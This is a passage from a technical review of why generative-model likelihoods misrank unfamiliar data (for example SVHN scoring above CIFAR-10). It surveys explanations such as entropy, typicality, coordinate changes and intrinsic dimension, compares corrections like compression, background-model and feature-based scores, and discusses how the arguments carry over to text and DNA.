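Flagging high likelihood instead of low would catch the house numbers in the first two rows, but it would make the near-perfect detectors in the last two rows useless. To choose between the two rules, an operator would have to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

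Whether the reversal occurs depends on the model and how the images are prepared, as well as on the pair of datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues found a clear reversal for FashionMNIST and MNIST with Glow, but Kim and Yoon got an AUROC of 0.88 for the same pair with their residual flow, after enlarging the images and copying the grey channel three times.

The effect also occurs in data other than photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) studies a diffusion model of proteins bound to small molecules. The model generally gave unfamiliar protein families lower likelihood than its training data, but it gave one family, the α-carbonic anhydrases, higher likelihood.

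### Low-level image statistics

Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that their models had mostly learned low-level statistics, such as the range of pixel values, and little about what the images show. To explain the reversal, they approximated the log-density around the average image by a quadratic. If two collections have the same average image, the lead of the foreign collection q over the training data is then roughly

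E_q[log p] − E_train[log p] ≈ ½ Tr{H(Σ_q − Σ_train)}.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, and the two Σ are the datasets' covariance matrices. For a simplified version of Glow, the relevant entries of H are negative regardless of what the network has learned, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. Summed over pixels, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN's house numbers have about the same average as CIFAR-10's photographs but vary less around it, which the authors describe as SVHN sitting inside CIFAR-10.

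Experiments matched two predictions of this explanation. ImageNet has the highest variance of these collections, so a model trained on it should assign higher likelihoods to all the others, as Glow did. Reducing an image's contrast should also raise its likelihood, and when Nalisnick and colleagues moved the pixel values of both collections towards mid-grey, the likelihoods of both went up.

The argument is only approximate, though, and its strongest form was derived for the simplified Glow. It also leaves out how pixels relate to each other. A collection of plain images, each a single random shade, could have a large variance at every pixel, yet Glow gives its highest likelihoods to plain images (0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model).

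Relations between pixel values affect likelihood even within the training distribution. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) includes a histogram of log-probabilities for 50,000 ImageNet test images. Greyscale images form a separate peak at much higher probability than the colour images because their three colour channels are identical, which makes two of every three values redundant. Here the likelihood separates images by whether they have colour, which doesn't indicate whether they belong in ImageNet.

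If likelihood mostly reflects such statistics, it should be nearly useless for distinguishing datasets that differ only in the objects they show. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are such a pair, and the diffusion model's AUROC of 0.521 on them is barely better than guessing. The ELBO weights fine texture heavily, which makes this result more likely.

### Entropy

A more general explanation covers any model with a likelihood. In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem start from a standard identity. If q is the distribution of the foreign data and p is the model, then

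E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q, p).

H(q) = −E_q[log q(x)] is the entropy of the foreign data, which measures how varied and unpredictable they are. KL(q, p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q and p are equal and positive otherwise. Only the divergence measures unfamiliarity. Foreign data with much lower entropy than the training data can get the higher likelihood despite a large divergence.

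A Gaussian example shows this exactly. The model is N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, in every dimension, and it fits its training data perfectly. The unfamiliar data come from N(0, 0.01), so they cluster closely around the mean. Values are in nats (natural-log units) per dimension.

| Data from | Entropy | Divergence from the model | Average log-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 1.419 | 0 | −1.419 |
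| N(0, 0.01) | −0.884 | 1.808 | −0.924 |

Unfamiliarity lowers the foreign data's average log-likelihood by 1.808 nats per dimension, but their simplicity, meaning their lower entropy (which can be negative for continuous data), raises it by 2.303. Their log-likelihood is therefore 0.495 nats per dimension higher than that of the familiar data, or about 1,520 nats higher over 3,072 dimensions.

With an average lead this large, likelihood also fails on nearly every individual item. The log-density of a single normal item has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem apply Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. Here it implies that a random foreign item has a higher density than a random normal one in at least 99.9% of pairs, so the AUROC is practically zero even though the model is perfect.

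Swapping the roles gives the opposite result. A model N(0, 0.01) gives its own samples an average log-likelihood of 0.884 nats per dimension and samples from N(0, 1) an average of −48.6, so it detects every N(0, 1) sample. The same asymmetry appears between house numbers and photographs.

The Glow results allow a rough version of this calculation for real images. New images of house numbers take 2.057 bits per dimension under a model trained on house numbers and 2.389 under a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, so unfamiliarity adds about 0.33 bits. New CIFAR-10 photographs take 3.464 bits under their own model, 1.41 more than house numbers take under theirs. This difference in complexity is about four times the increase from unfamiliarity. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the ratio is about three. These figures are not pure entropies because each model fits its own data imperfectly.

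Entropy alone can't explain the ranking. If it did, swapping the training and test datasets would turn an AUROC above 0.5 into one below it. This happens with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But with CIFAR-10 and CelebA, both models in the table score above 0.5 whichever dataset they are trained on, so the divergence must sometimes outweigh the difference in entropy.

Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by adding Gaussian noise to the house-number images, which raised their entropy, and computing likelihoods with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. As the noise increased, the AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 1 at a standard deviation of about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than three of the usual 256 brightness levels, so the digits would still be readable. The result supports the explanation, but noise can also increase the divergence, so the test doesn't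 separate the two terms.

Some researchers blame poor model fit instead. CIFAR-10 has no class of house numbers, so a perfect model of it might assign them zero density. The divergence would then be infinite, and the detector would flag every house number. Real models do not behave this way, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset makes the two distributions overlap. The divergence is then finite, though it could still be very large.

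A better model would remove the reversal only if house numbers were practically impossible in the training distribution, not just very rare. Suppose they make up one photograph in a billion. A perfect model then gives each house number at least a billionth of the density that a perfect model of house numbers alone would give it. This lowers the log-likelihood by at most about 30 bits, while the difference in complexity is over 4,000 bits by Glow's figures.

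### Density and probability mass

A model can give house numbers high density and yet never generate any, because density is probability per unit of volume. The chance of generating an image from a region, called its probability mass, is the density multiplied by the region's volume.

In high dimensions, differences in volume can outweigh huge differences in density. The log-density of N(0, 1) in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, 1,536 nats above the average for samples. But nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the centre, because there is far more volume at that distance. Halving the radius of a ball in this space divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷². The foreign data from N(0, 0.01) lie only about 5.5 units from the centre, where the density is very high but the model almost never generates anything.

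The typical set consists of the items whose log-density is close to the average, −H(p), and it contains nearly all the samples. An item can fall outside it because its density is too high or too low, so some researchers test for typicality instead of only for low likelihood.

Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the difference with an image of 15,625 pixels, almost all close to black and roughly one in a thousand white. The white pixels have nearly identical colours, while the dark ones are spread over a thousand times the volume of colour space, so the two groups have the same density. A detector based on density therefore flags neither group, although most people would call the white pixels anomalies. It flags only one particular shade of dark grey, which nobody would notice.

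The distinction between density and mass explains how a region can have high density but contain almost no probability mass, but it doesn't predict which unfamiliar images will fall there. Predicting that requires the entropy explanation or something like it. Searching for the images with the highest density gives a good idea of what such regions contain.

### The images with the highest density

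In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg looked for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. They ran the normal sampler down to a chosen noise level, then stopped adding noise and followed a deterministic path towards the most likely clean image given the noisy one. The path leads exactly to that image only for Gaussian data, but it worked well in practice. With a CIFAR-10 model, they compared the results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher density.

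The images they found look nothing like good samples. Switching methods at high noise gave almost blank images, and switching at low noise gave blurry pictures. Switching at moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons. A cartoon keeps the large shapes and replaces the texture with flat areas of colour, so it resembles a photograph that has lost its unpredictable details.

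Karczewski and colleagues then blurred photographs of faces and measured the density again. Blurring always raised the density, and more blur raised it further. They also compared the log-density with the image's size as a PNG file, a compressed format in which simple images take up less space. Smaller files had higher density, with a correlation of 97%. This figure probably overstates the link for ordinary photographs, because six-sevenths of the 1,344 images were blurred copies, some extremely blurred, and a wide range of values makes a correlation look stronger.

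A ranking of ordinary images shows a similar pattern. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranks ImageNet photographs by a score that combines a model's log-densities with and without the class label. When the weight ω is low, the highest-ranked hammerhead sharks are pictures with simple compositions. A clear anomaly in that class, a picture of what seems to be a great white shark with sabre teeth added, reaches the bottom of the ranking only when ω is high.

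This is close to the worst case for a likelihood alarm, because a blank or blurred image from a failing generator would get a higher likelihood than a normal image from a working one.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh make a more basic objection to using likelihood than those based on the data or how models fit them. Their objection holds even for a perfect model, in any number of dimensions. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures volume.

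The brightness b of a single pixel, between 0 and 1, might have a density of 1.5 at b = 0.04 and 0.75 at b = 0.64, so the dark value looks more normal. Storing the square root of the brightness instead, which is roughly what many image formats do, stretches the dark end of the scale and compresses the bright end. This multiplies the density by 2√b, giving 0.6 for the dark value and 1.2 for the bright one. The ranking has reversed, although the pixel is the same and no information has been lost.

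For any invertible change of coordinates f, the rule is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where the determinant of the Jacobian matrix J measures how much f stretches the space around x. Le Lan and Dinh prove that one can choose f to give every point almost any density one likes. Let s(x) be the desired density, which must be continuous and stay above some positive number. Keep all coordinates except the last, and replace the last one by the integral of p/s along it. The stretching factor is then p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. With s = 1 everywhere, all points have the same density and the detector can't rank them at all.

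Requiring a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, does not avoid this problem. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a transformation that swaps the densities of any two chosen points but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. An inlier and an outlier can therefore exchange densities while the histogram of densities stays the same.

Their conclusion rests on the principle that whether something is an anomaly depends on the thing itself, not on how it is encoded. With unlimited data, a good detector should therefore give the same answer in any coordinates, but a density threshold can give different answers.

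The theorem shows that when a density-based detector works, its success depends partly on the choice of coordinates, which camera makers and dataset builders made for other reasons. Nobody picks coordinates to fool a detector, and the theorem doesn't show that densities of pixel values must fail. It also doesn't predict that simple images will score high.

### When low density is the best possible alarm

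In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Järve, Haavel and Kull defend the density alarm with a proof that it is optimal under one assumption. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, the best possible detector ranks items by the ratio

r(x) = p_anomaly(x) / p_normal(x).

No other score detects more anomalies than r at the same false positive rate. If the anomalies are uniformly distributed, the numerator of r is constant, and ranking by r is the same as ranking by low density, which therefore gives the highest possible AUROC.

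This assumption severely limits the proof for images. Uniformly distributed pixel values look like television static, so the proof covers only the detection of static. A uniformly random image takes 8 bits per pixel value to encode, while images of house numbers take about 2 under a model trained on them. Images of house numbers are therefore very far from uniform, and the proof gives no reason to expect the detector to catch them.

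Uniformity also depends on the coordinates. If brightness is uniformly distributed, for example, its square root is not. The proof is therefore consistent with the objection of Le Lan and Dinh, who describe density scoring as a ratio whose numerator, the distribution of anomalies, is uniform. Choosing coordinates amounts to guessing what the anomalies will be like. Järve and colleagues suggest that some change of coordinates may always make the anomalies uniform, but finding it would require knowing how the anomalies are distributed.

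With different anomalies, a perfect model may not be the best one to use. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example with normal data from N(0, 1) and anomalies from N(2, 1). The perfect model flags points far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left of all the data gives lower density to points further right, so it ranks items exactly as r does and reaches 0.92. The paper also reports that, among flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with better likelihoods on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

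Choosing better coordinates can still help. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of an image classifier instead of on pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, its likelihood achieved an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.52 for the pixel-based diffusion model of Heng and colleagues. But a classifier's features reflect a human decision about which differences between images matter, so this detector no longer relies on the data's density alone.

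### Which arguments apply to text

A text is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so a language model assigns it a probability instead of a density. The entropy identity holds unchanged, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note for discrete data in general. Text that is simpler and more repetitive than the training data can therefore get a higher likelihood than normal text. DiffusionGemma's confident repeating loops fit this pattern.

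A model's most probable text can be one it almost never writes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens independently, choosing "ha" with probability 0.6 and "ho" with probability 0.4. The most probable text is "ha" 1,000 times, with a log-probability of −511. A typical text has about 600 "ha" tokens and 400 "ho" tokens, and a log-probability of about −673. Because there are far more ways to mix the two words, the model will almost certainly never produce the all-"ha" text, yet a likelihood alarm would rate that text as the most normal.

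The argument about coordinates doesn't apply directly to text, because words have no volume to stretch, so replacing each one with a code number leaves every probability unchanged. It does apply to models that add Gaussian noise to token embeddings, such as Sigma, if a detector uses the density of the embeddings.

Le Lan and Dinh point out a related problem with discrete data, where someone has to decide which outputs count as different. Suppose a model is asked when a shop opens. It gives the correct answer, nine o'clock, with a total probability of 0.6, split equally among four phrasings, and a wrong answer with probability 0.3 in a single phrasing. Each correct phrasing has a probability of 0.15, so the alarm rates the wrong answer as more normal. Adding up the probabilities of the correct phrasings would fix the ranking, but the software would first have to identify which phrasings mean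 the same thing. The choice of tokens has similar effects, since a model may be able to produce the same string from different token sequences, each with its own probability.

The optimality proof also holds for text, with sums in place of integrals. Uniformly distributed anomalies are then random strings of tokens, and low probability is the best possible signal for detecting them. This guarantee does not cover fluent false statements or clear instructions for doing something dangerous, because they are very different from random strings.

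## Can the likelihood be corrected so that it ranks unfamiliar data properly?

Since 2019, researchers have proposed many corrections to the likelihood. Many of their tests include flagging SVHN house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, a task on which plain likelihood fails badly. Several corrections raise the AUROC on this task from below 0.1 to above 0.9. But plain likelihood is nearly perfect at the reverse task, flagging CIFAR-10 photographs with a model trained on SVHN, and a useful correction must preserve that performance.

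### Flagging likelihoods that are too high or too low

A typicality test flags likelihoods that are far above the average as well as those far below it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test for a batch of M items. The software computes

D = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

and flags the whole batch if D is above a threshold. H is the model's entropy, which they estimated by the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the threshold, they drew many batches of M normal images that the model had not seen and took the value that 99% of these batches stayed below.

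The test works much better on larger batches. Suppose normal items have an average negative log-likelihood of 100, foreign items have an average of 85, and both have a standard deviation of 10. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test flags single items more than 25.8 away from 100, which catches only 14% of the foreign ones. The average of ten items has a standard deviation of 3.2, so the threshold falls to 8.1 and the test catches 98% of foreign batches.

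The results for Glow, the normalizing flow from the earlier experiments, follow this pattern. The table gives the percentage of foreign batches that the test flagged, with false positive rates of at most 2%.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
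| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

Larger batches don't help if the foreign items have the same average likelihood as the normal ones. A PixelCNN model trained on FashionMNIST flagged only 1% of batches of letter images, even with 25 letters per batch. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs as a group were closer to the training average than new faces were, so no threshold could have separated the two groups.

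The test also assumes that all items in a batch come from the same source. The evidence is mixed for an operator who checks a model's outputs one at a time (M = 1). Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tried a single-image version with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.845 for house numbers but fell from 0.621 to 0.458 for celebrity faces, which means that a face was closer to the average likelihood than a CIFAR-10 photograph more often than not.

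Diffusion models did worse on house numbers. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) applied the single-image test to a standard diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.53. Two cascaded models, which generate a coarse image first and then add finer detail, scored 0.71 and 0.74. They also fitted CIFAR-10 better, at about 2.35 bits per dimension versus 2.49, but still ranked the house number as more normal in over a quarter of pairs.

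### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

Serrà and colleagues blame the misranking on image complexity, which they measured by the size of the image after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was below −0.9. Compressed size alone detected house numbers about as badly as Glow's likelihood did, with an AUROC of 0.077.

Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

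S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.1 bits as a compressed file, while an image of a house number takes 2.4 bits under the model and 2.6 bits compressed. Subtracting the compressed size from the model's gives scores of −0.6 for the photograph and −0.2 for the house number, so the house number now looks more anomalous. A compressor that uses L bits for an image implicitly assigns it the probability 2^(−L), so the score S is a log-likelihood ratio between a general-purpose model of images and the trained one.

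The table gives AUROCs for two models trained on CIFAR-10, using the compressor FLIF. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Compared with CIFAR-10 training images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
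| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works well for house numbers, but much less well for collections whose images are about as complex as CIFAR-10's. The Glow figures are also somewhat too high because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the normal items. The last row shows that the corrected score partly separates even new CIFAR-10 images from the training images, so some of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may reflect only that the model had not seen the images before.

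The choice of compressor also affects detection. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. On house numbers, JPEG2000 performed best of the three.

### Comparing with a background model

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a second trained network, called a background model, as the reference model. The paper treats an image as a background plus a meaningful part, such as a shoe on a black surface. In its PixelCNN++ model of FashionMNIST, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. MNIST digits had a high likelihood because they have large black areas.

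The background model has the same architecture as the main one but learns from damaged data. The software replaces each pixel value with a random one with a probability of usually 10% to 20%, which destroys most of the meaningful structure but keeps the general statistics. The detector then computes

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and flags low values. If both models give a black pixel a probability of 0.99, it adds nothing to the ratio. A pixel on the edge of a shoe might have a probability of 0.5 under the main model and 0.1 under the background model, which adds ln 5 = 1.61.

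The ratio raised the AUROC for MNIST digits from 0.089 to 0.994 and the AUROC for SVHN house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model from 0.095 to 0.93. At a threshold that detected 80% of the house numbers, the false positive rate fell from 100% to about 6%. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) repeated the method with a different PixelCNN++ network and got slightly lower AUROCs.

But choosing the amount of damage requires some real or simulated anomalies. Ren and colleagues tuned it on greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 images before testing on house numbers, and on letters before testing on digits. The tuning sets differ from the test sets but resemble them, since greyscale images, like house numbers, get unusually high likelihoods.

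### Using the low-noise part of the ELBO

A diffusion model can provide its own reference, because its ELBO is a sum over noise levels. Goodier and Campbell (2023) argue in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that image complexity mainly affects the terms at low noise. A little noise is easier to spot on a plain surface than in fur or grass, so a simple image gets a small error at low noise even if it is unfamiliar.

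Goodier and Campbell's detector takes the average error over all noise levels and subtracts the average over the low ones. Suppose a photograph has an average error of 0.12 overall and 0.30 at low noise, and a house number has 0.10 and 0.20. The differences are −0.18 and −0.10, so the house number scores higher even though both its errors are smaller. The difference is only loosely a likelihood ratio, because the detector uses absolute instead of squared errors and gives more weight to high noise, so neither average is a true ELBO.

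With a model trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST digits rose from 0.784 for the overall error to 1.000. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it rose from 0.941 to between 0.947 and 0.964, depending on the cutoff between low and high noise. The starting value of 0.941 is hard to explain. The plot shows a higher average error for the CIFAR-10 photographs than for the house numbers at all noise levels, so a detector that flags high errors should score below 0.5. Perhaps the detector flagged low errors for this pair, in which case the baseline already relied on knowing which images were foreign.

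### High density with almost no mass around it

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, address why a model can give images of house numbers high density yet never generate any. Two of them, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, had earlier proposed the entropy explanation. The new explanation instead uses local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change while staying in the region where the model concentrates its probability.

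Suppose a model of three-dimensional data puts nearly all its probability on a thin sheet, 1 unit wide in two directions and 10⁻⁷ thick. It puts the remaining one-millionth on a thread 1 unit long and 10⁻⁷ thick in the other two directions. The sheet has dimension 2 and the thread has dimension 1. The density is roughly 1/10⁻⁷ = 10⁷ on the sheet and 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹⁴ = 10⁸ on the thread. A point on the thread therefore has ten times the density of a point on the sheet, although only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

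In general, if the region extends over a distance σ in some directions and a much smaller distance ε in the others, the volume around a point in d dimensions is proportional to

εᵈ (σ/ε)^LID,

where LID is the local intrinsic dimension. Each dimension fewer divides the volume by σ/ε, so foreign data of low dimension can combine a high density with very little probability mass. This also explains why the misranking goes only one way. If the foreign data had a higher dimension than the training data, a high density over their large volume would add up to a large mass, and the model would often generate such images.

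To estimate an image's intrinsic dimension with a diffusion model, the software makes many slightly noisy copies of the image and computes the score at each one. The scores point back towards the region of high density, at right angles to it. The number of independent directions among them is therefore the number of dimensions that lead out of the region, and subtracting it from the total number of dimensions gives the intrinsic dimension. The method needs more noisy copies than the image has pixel values, so a single 32 by 32 colour image takes over 3,072 runs of the denoiser.

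The detector sets one threshold for likelihood and another for intrinsic dimension. It flags an image if either value is below its threshold, so it still flags an image with a high likelihood if the intrinsic dimension is low.

### The same corrections on easy pairs

Kamkari and colleagues compared their detector with three of the corrections above, using the same trained flow or diffusion model for each comparison. The table lists AUROCs for each pair of datasets, with the training data named first and the unfamiliar data second.

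| Model and detector | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | SVHN / CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Flow, compressed size | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Flow, background model | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Flow, two thresholds | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion, likelihood | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
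| Diffusion, low-noise ratio | 0.829 | 0.553 | 0.326 | 0.357 |
| Diffusion, two thresholds | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The three older corrections do much worse than plain likelihood on the last two pairs. Photographs are hard to compress, so subtracting the compressed size removes much of the signal that makes them easy to detect with a model of house numbers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Resultant* that a new detector should match or beat the likelihood on every pair, and that most proposals in the literature don't.

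The background ratio scored 0.299 with a flow model on the pair where Ren and colleagues had reported 0.93 with a PixelCNN++, so the method seems to depend heavily on the type of model. Kamkari and colleagues also had to adapt the low-noise ratio to their kind of diffusion model, and they say this is why its scores are lower than the published ones.

The two-threshold detector's AUROC is never lower than that of likelihood alone, but the way it was computed guarantees this. For each false positive rate, Kamkari and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most anomalies. They could always set the dimension threshold so low that it never flagged anything, which leaves likelihood alone. An operator must fix both thresholds before seeing any anomalies, so the detector would probably do worse in practice. Even with the best thresholds, its AUROC was only about 0.65 for celebrity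 faces under a CIFAR-10 model.

### Measuring likelihood on features instead of pixels

Another approach keeps the same formula but applies it to different data. An encoder, usually a network trained on some other task, turns each image into a few hundred or thousand numbers called features. A small diffusion model then learns the distribution of the features of normal images, and the detector flags images whose features have low likelihood.

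*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ImageNet as the normal data and four other image collections as anomalies. It compared the likelihood with two standard detectors that need no class labels for the normal data. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image is from similar training images in feature space. The residual detector measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. The table gives average AUROCs for five encoders.

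| Encoder | Type of network | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | transformer | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| DINOv2 | transformer | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| Swin | transformer | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| ResNet50d | convolutional | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.870 |
| MAE | transformer | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

The choice of encoder makes a much larger difference than the choice of detector. With features from MAE, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, the likelihood inverted the ranking on one collection, the iNaturalist species photographs (0.414), so the old failure can still occur when features replace pixels. With ViT, adding class information raised the average to 0.964, just above the 0.962 of ViM, the best of the other detectors that use class information.

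Järve and colleagues got weaker results with features from ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets into near ones, which resemble the normal data, and far ones.

| Normal data | Likelihood, near | Nearest neighbours, near | Likelihood, far | Nearest neighbours, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.824 |
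| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 | 0.816 | 0.638 | 0.932 |

Both studies found that likelihood can work on features where it fails on pixels, and that it is rarely much better than a simple distance. Their results differ on large, varied collections. Ding and colleagues scored 0.952 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while Järve and colleagues scored close to chance with 200.

The encoder is probably part of the reason, since Ding and colleagues also did worse with convolutional networks. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained. One of their tests supports this, since a plain Gaussian fitted to the same ImageNet-200 features beat the diffusion model, scoring 0.709 on near anomalies and 0.772 on far ones. In Ding and colleagues' tests with DINOv2, diffusion models that fitted the normal features better also detected anomalies better.

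### DNA sequences and text

Ren and colleagues also tested their ratio on DNA, which, like text, is a sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet. They trained an autoregressive model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. They used fragments from 60 classes discovered after 2016 as anomalies, and another 60 classes discovered in between for tuning.

Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626. It depended strongly on the share of the letters G and C, which varies between bacteria but is a poor guide to whether a class is new. The background ratio largely removed this dependence and raised the AUROC to 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. But at a threshold that caught 80% of the new bacteria, it still flagged 47% of the familiar ones. The gain was much smaller than on the images, perhaps because the new bacteria are close relatives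 of the known ones. The ratio worked better on genetically more distant classes.

For text, the compressor and the background model can give opposite results. The earlier model writes 1,000 tokens, choosing "ha" with probability 0.6 and "ho" with probability 0.4. If the software swaps 20% of the tokens in the training data for the other word, the background model learns probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44. The log-ratio is then about 69 for a text that repeats "ha" 1,000 times and about 3 for a typical text, so the repetitive text still scores as more normal.

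A compressor could store the repetitive text in about 20 bytes, or 111 nats. Subtracting this from the text's negative log-likelihood of 511 gives a corrected score of about 400. Typical texts have a negative log-likelihood of 673, and no compressor can store them in fewer nats on average, so their average score is at most zero. The corrected score therefore separates the repetitive text from typical ones. Real language models also use context, so a background model would fit ordinary sentences much less well than the full model, by a wider margin than here, and the likelihood ratio might work better.

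For a masked diffusion model, subtracting one ELBO from another can overestimate or underestimate the true log-ratio, because each ELBO is only a lower bound. Exact replay, with each model filling the blanks in its own order, avoids this bias where both samplers allow it.

### Each correction needs a guess about the anomalies

The optimal score for detecting anomalies is the ratio p_anomaly(x)/p_normal(x), but a generative model of normal data estimates only the denominator. Most of the corrections that work use outside information in place of the missing numerator. Serrà and colleagues use a general-purpose image compressor. Ren and colleagues use corrupted copies of the training data and tune the amount of corruption on other anomalies. Pretrained encoders add information learned from other data. Ding and colleagues' ViT, for example, was trained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled dataset much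 larger than the normal data in the test.

The single-item typicality test uses only the model and its training data, and its results are the least reliable. Kamkari and colleagues' detector also uses only these, but it assumes that any anomaly with a high likelihood has a lower dimension than normal data.

A correction based on a guess about what anomalies look like helps only if the real anomalies fit that guess. Subtracting the compressed size should expose a highly repetitive text. But a biography with one wrong date compresses about as well as the correct version, so the correction barely changes how the two rank by likelihood.

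## Do score and reconstruction signals avoid the failures of likelihood?

Besides the terms of an ELBO, a denoiser can provide a reconstruction of an item from any chosen noise level, the score at that level, and a measure of how its output changes when the input changes slightly. Since 2022, researchers have built anomaly detectors from all of these signals. Plain reconstruction error can rank anomalies as more normal than normal items, for the same reason likelihood can. The newer signals do better on standard image tests, but each still does little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one pair of datasets. Most of them also rely on tiny changes to the input, which aren't possible with text.

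### How a denoiser yields the score

Tweedie's formula is the name of the rule used earlier to compute the score from the denoiser's estimate x̂:

∇ log pₜ(xₜ) = (aₜx̂ − xₜ) / bₜ².

Here pₜ is the density of the noised data. The ideal x̂ is the average of all the clean items that could have produced xₜ, weighted by how probable each one is given xₜ.

If we knew the clean item was x₀, the noised item would follow a Gaussian centred on aₜx₀, and its score would be (aₜx₀ − xₜ)/bₜ². When several clean items are possible, the score is the weighted average of their scores. These scores differ only in x₀, so averaging them replaces x₀ with its weighted average, x̂.

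The earlier pixel has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a noised value of −0.5. Suppose its clean value is 0.8 with probability 0.75 and −0.8 with probability 0.25. The scores for these two clean values are 1.53 and 0.03, and their weighted average is 1.16. The formula gives the same result from x̂ = 0.4, since (0.24 + 0.5)/0.64 = 1.16. A detector based on the score and one based on the restored image therefore start from the same network output.

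### Why reconstruction error can invert the ranking

A reconstruction detector adds noise to an item, restores it, and flags the item if the result differs greatly from the original. This works only if a denoiser trained on familiar data restores unfamiliar data badly. But the image ELBO is also a weighted sum of squared denoising errors, so a detector that sums these errors with different weights may fail in the same way as likelihood.

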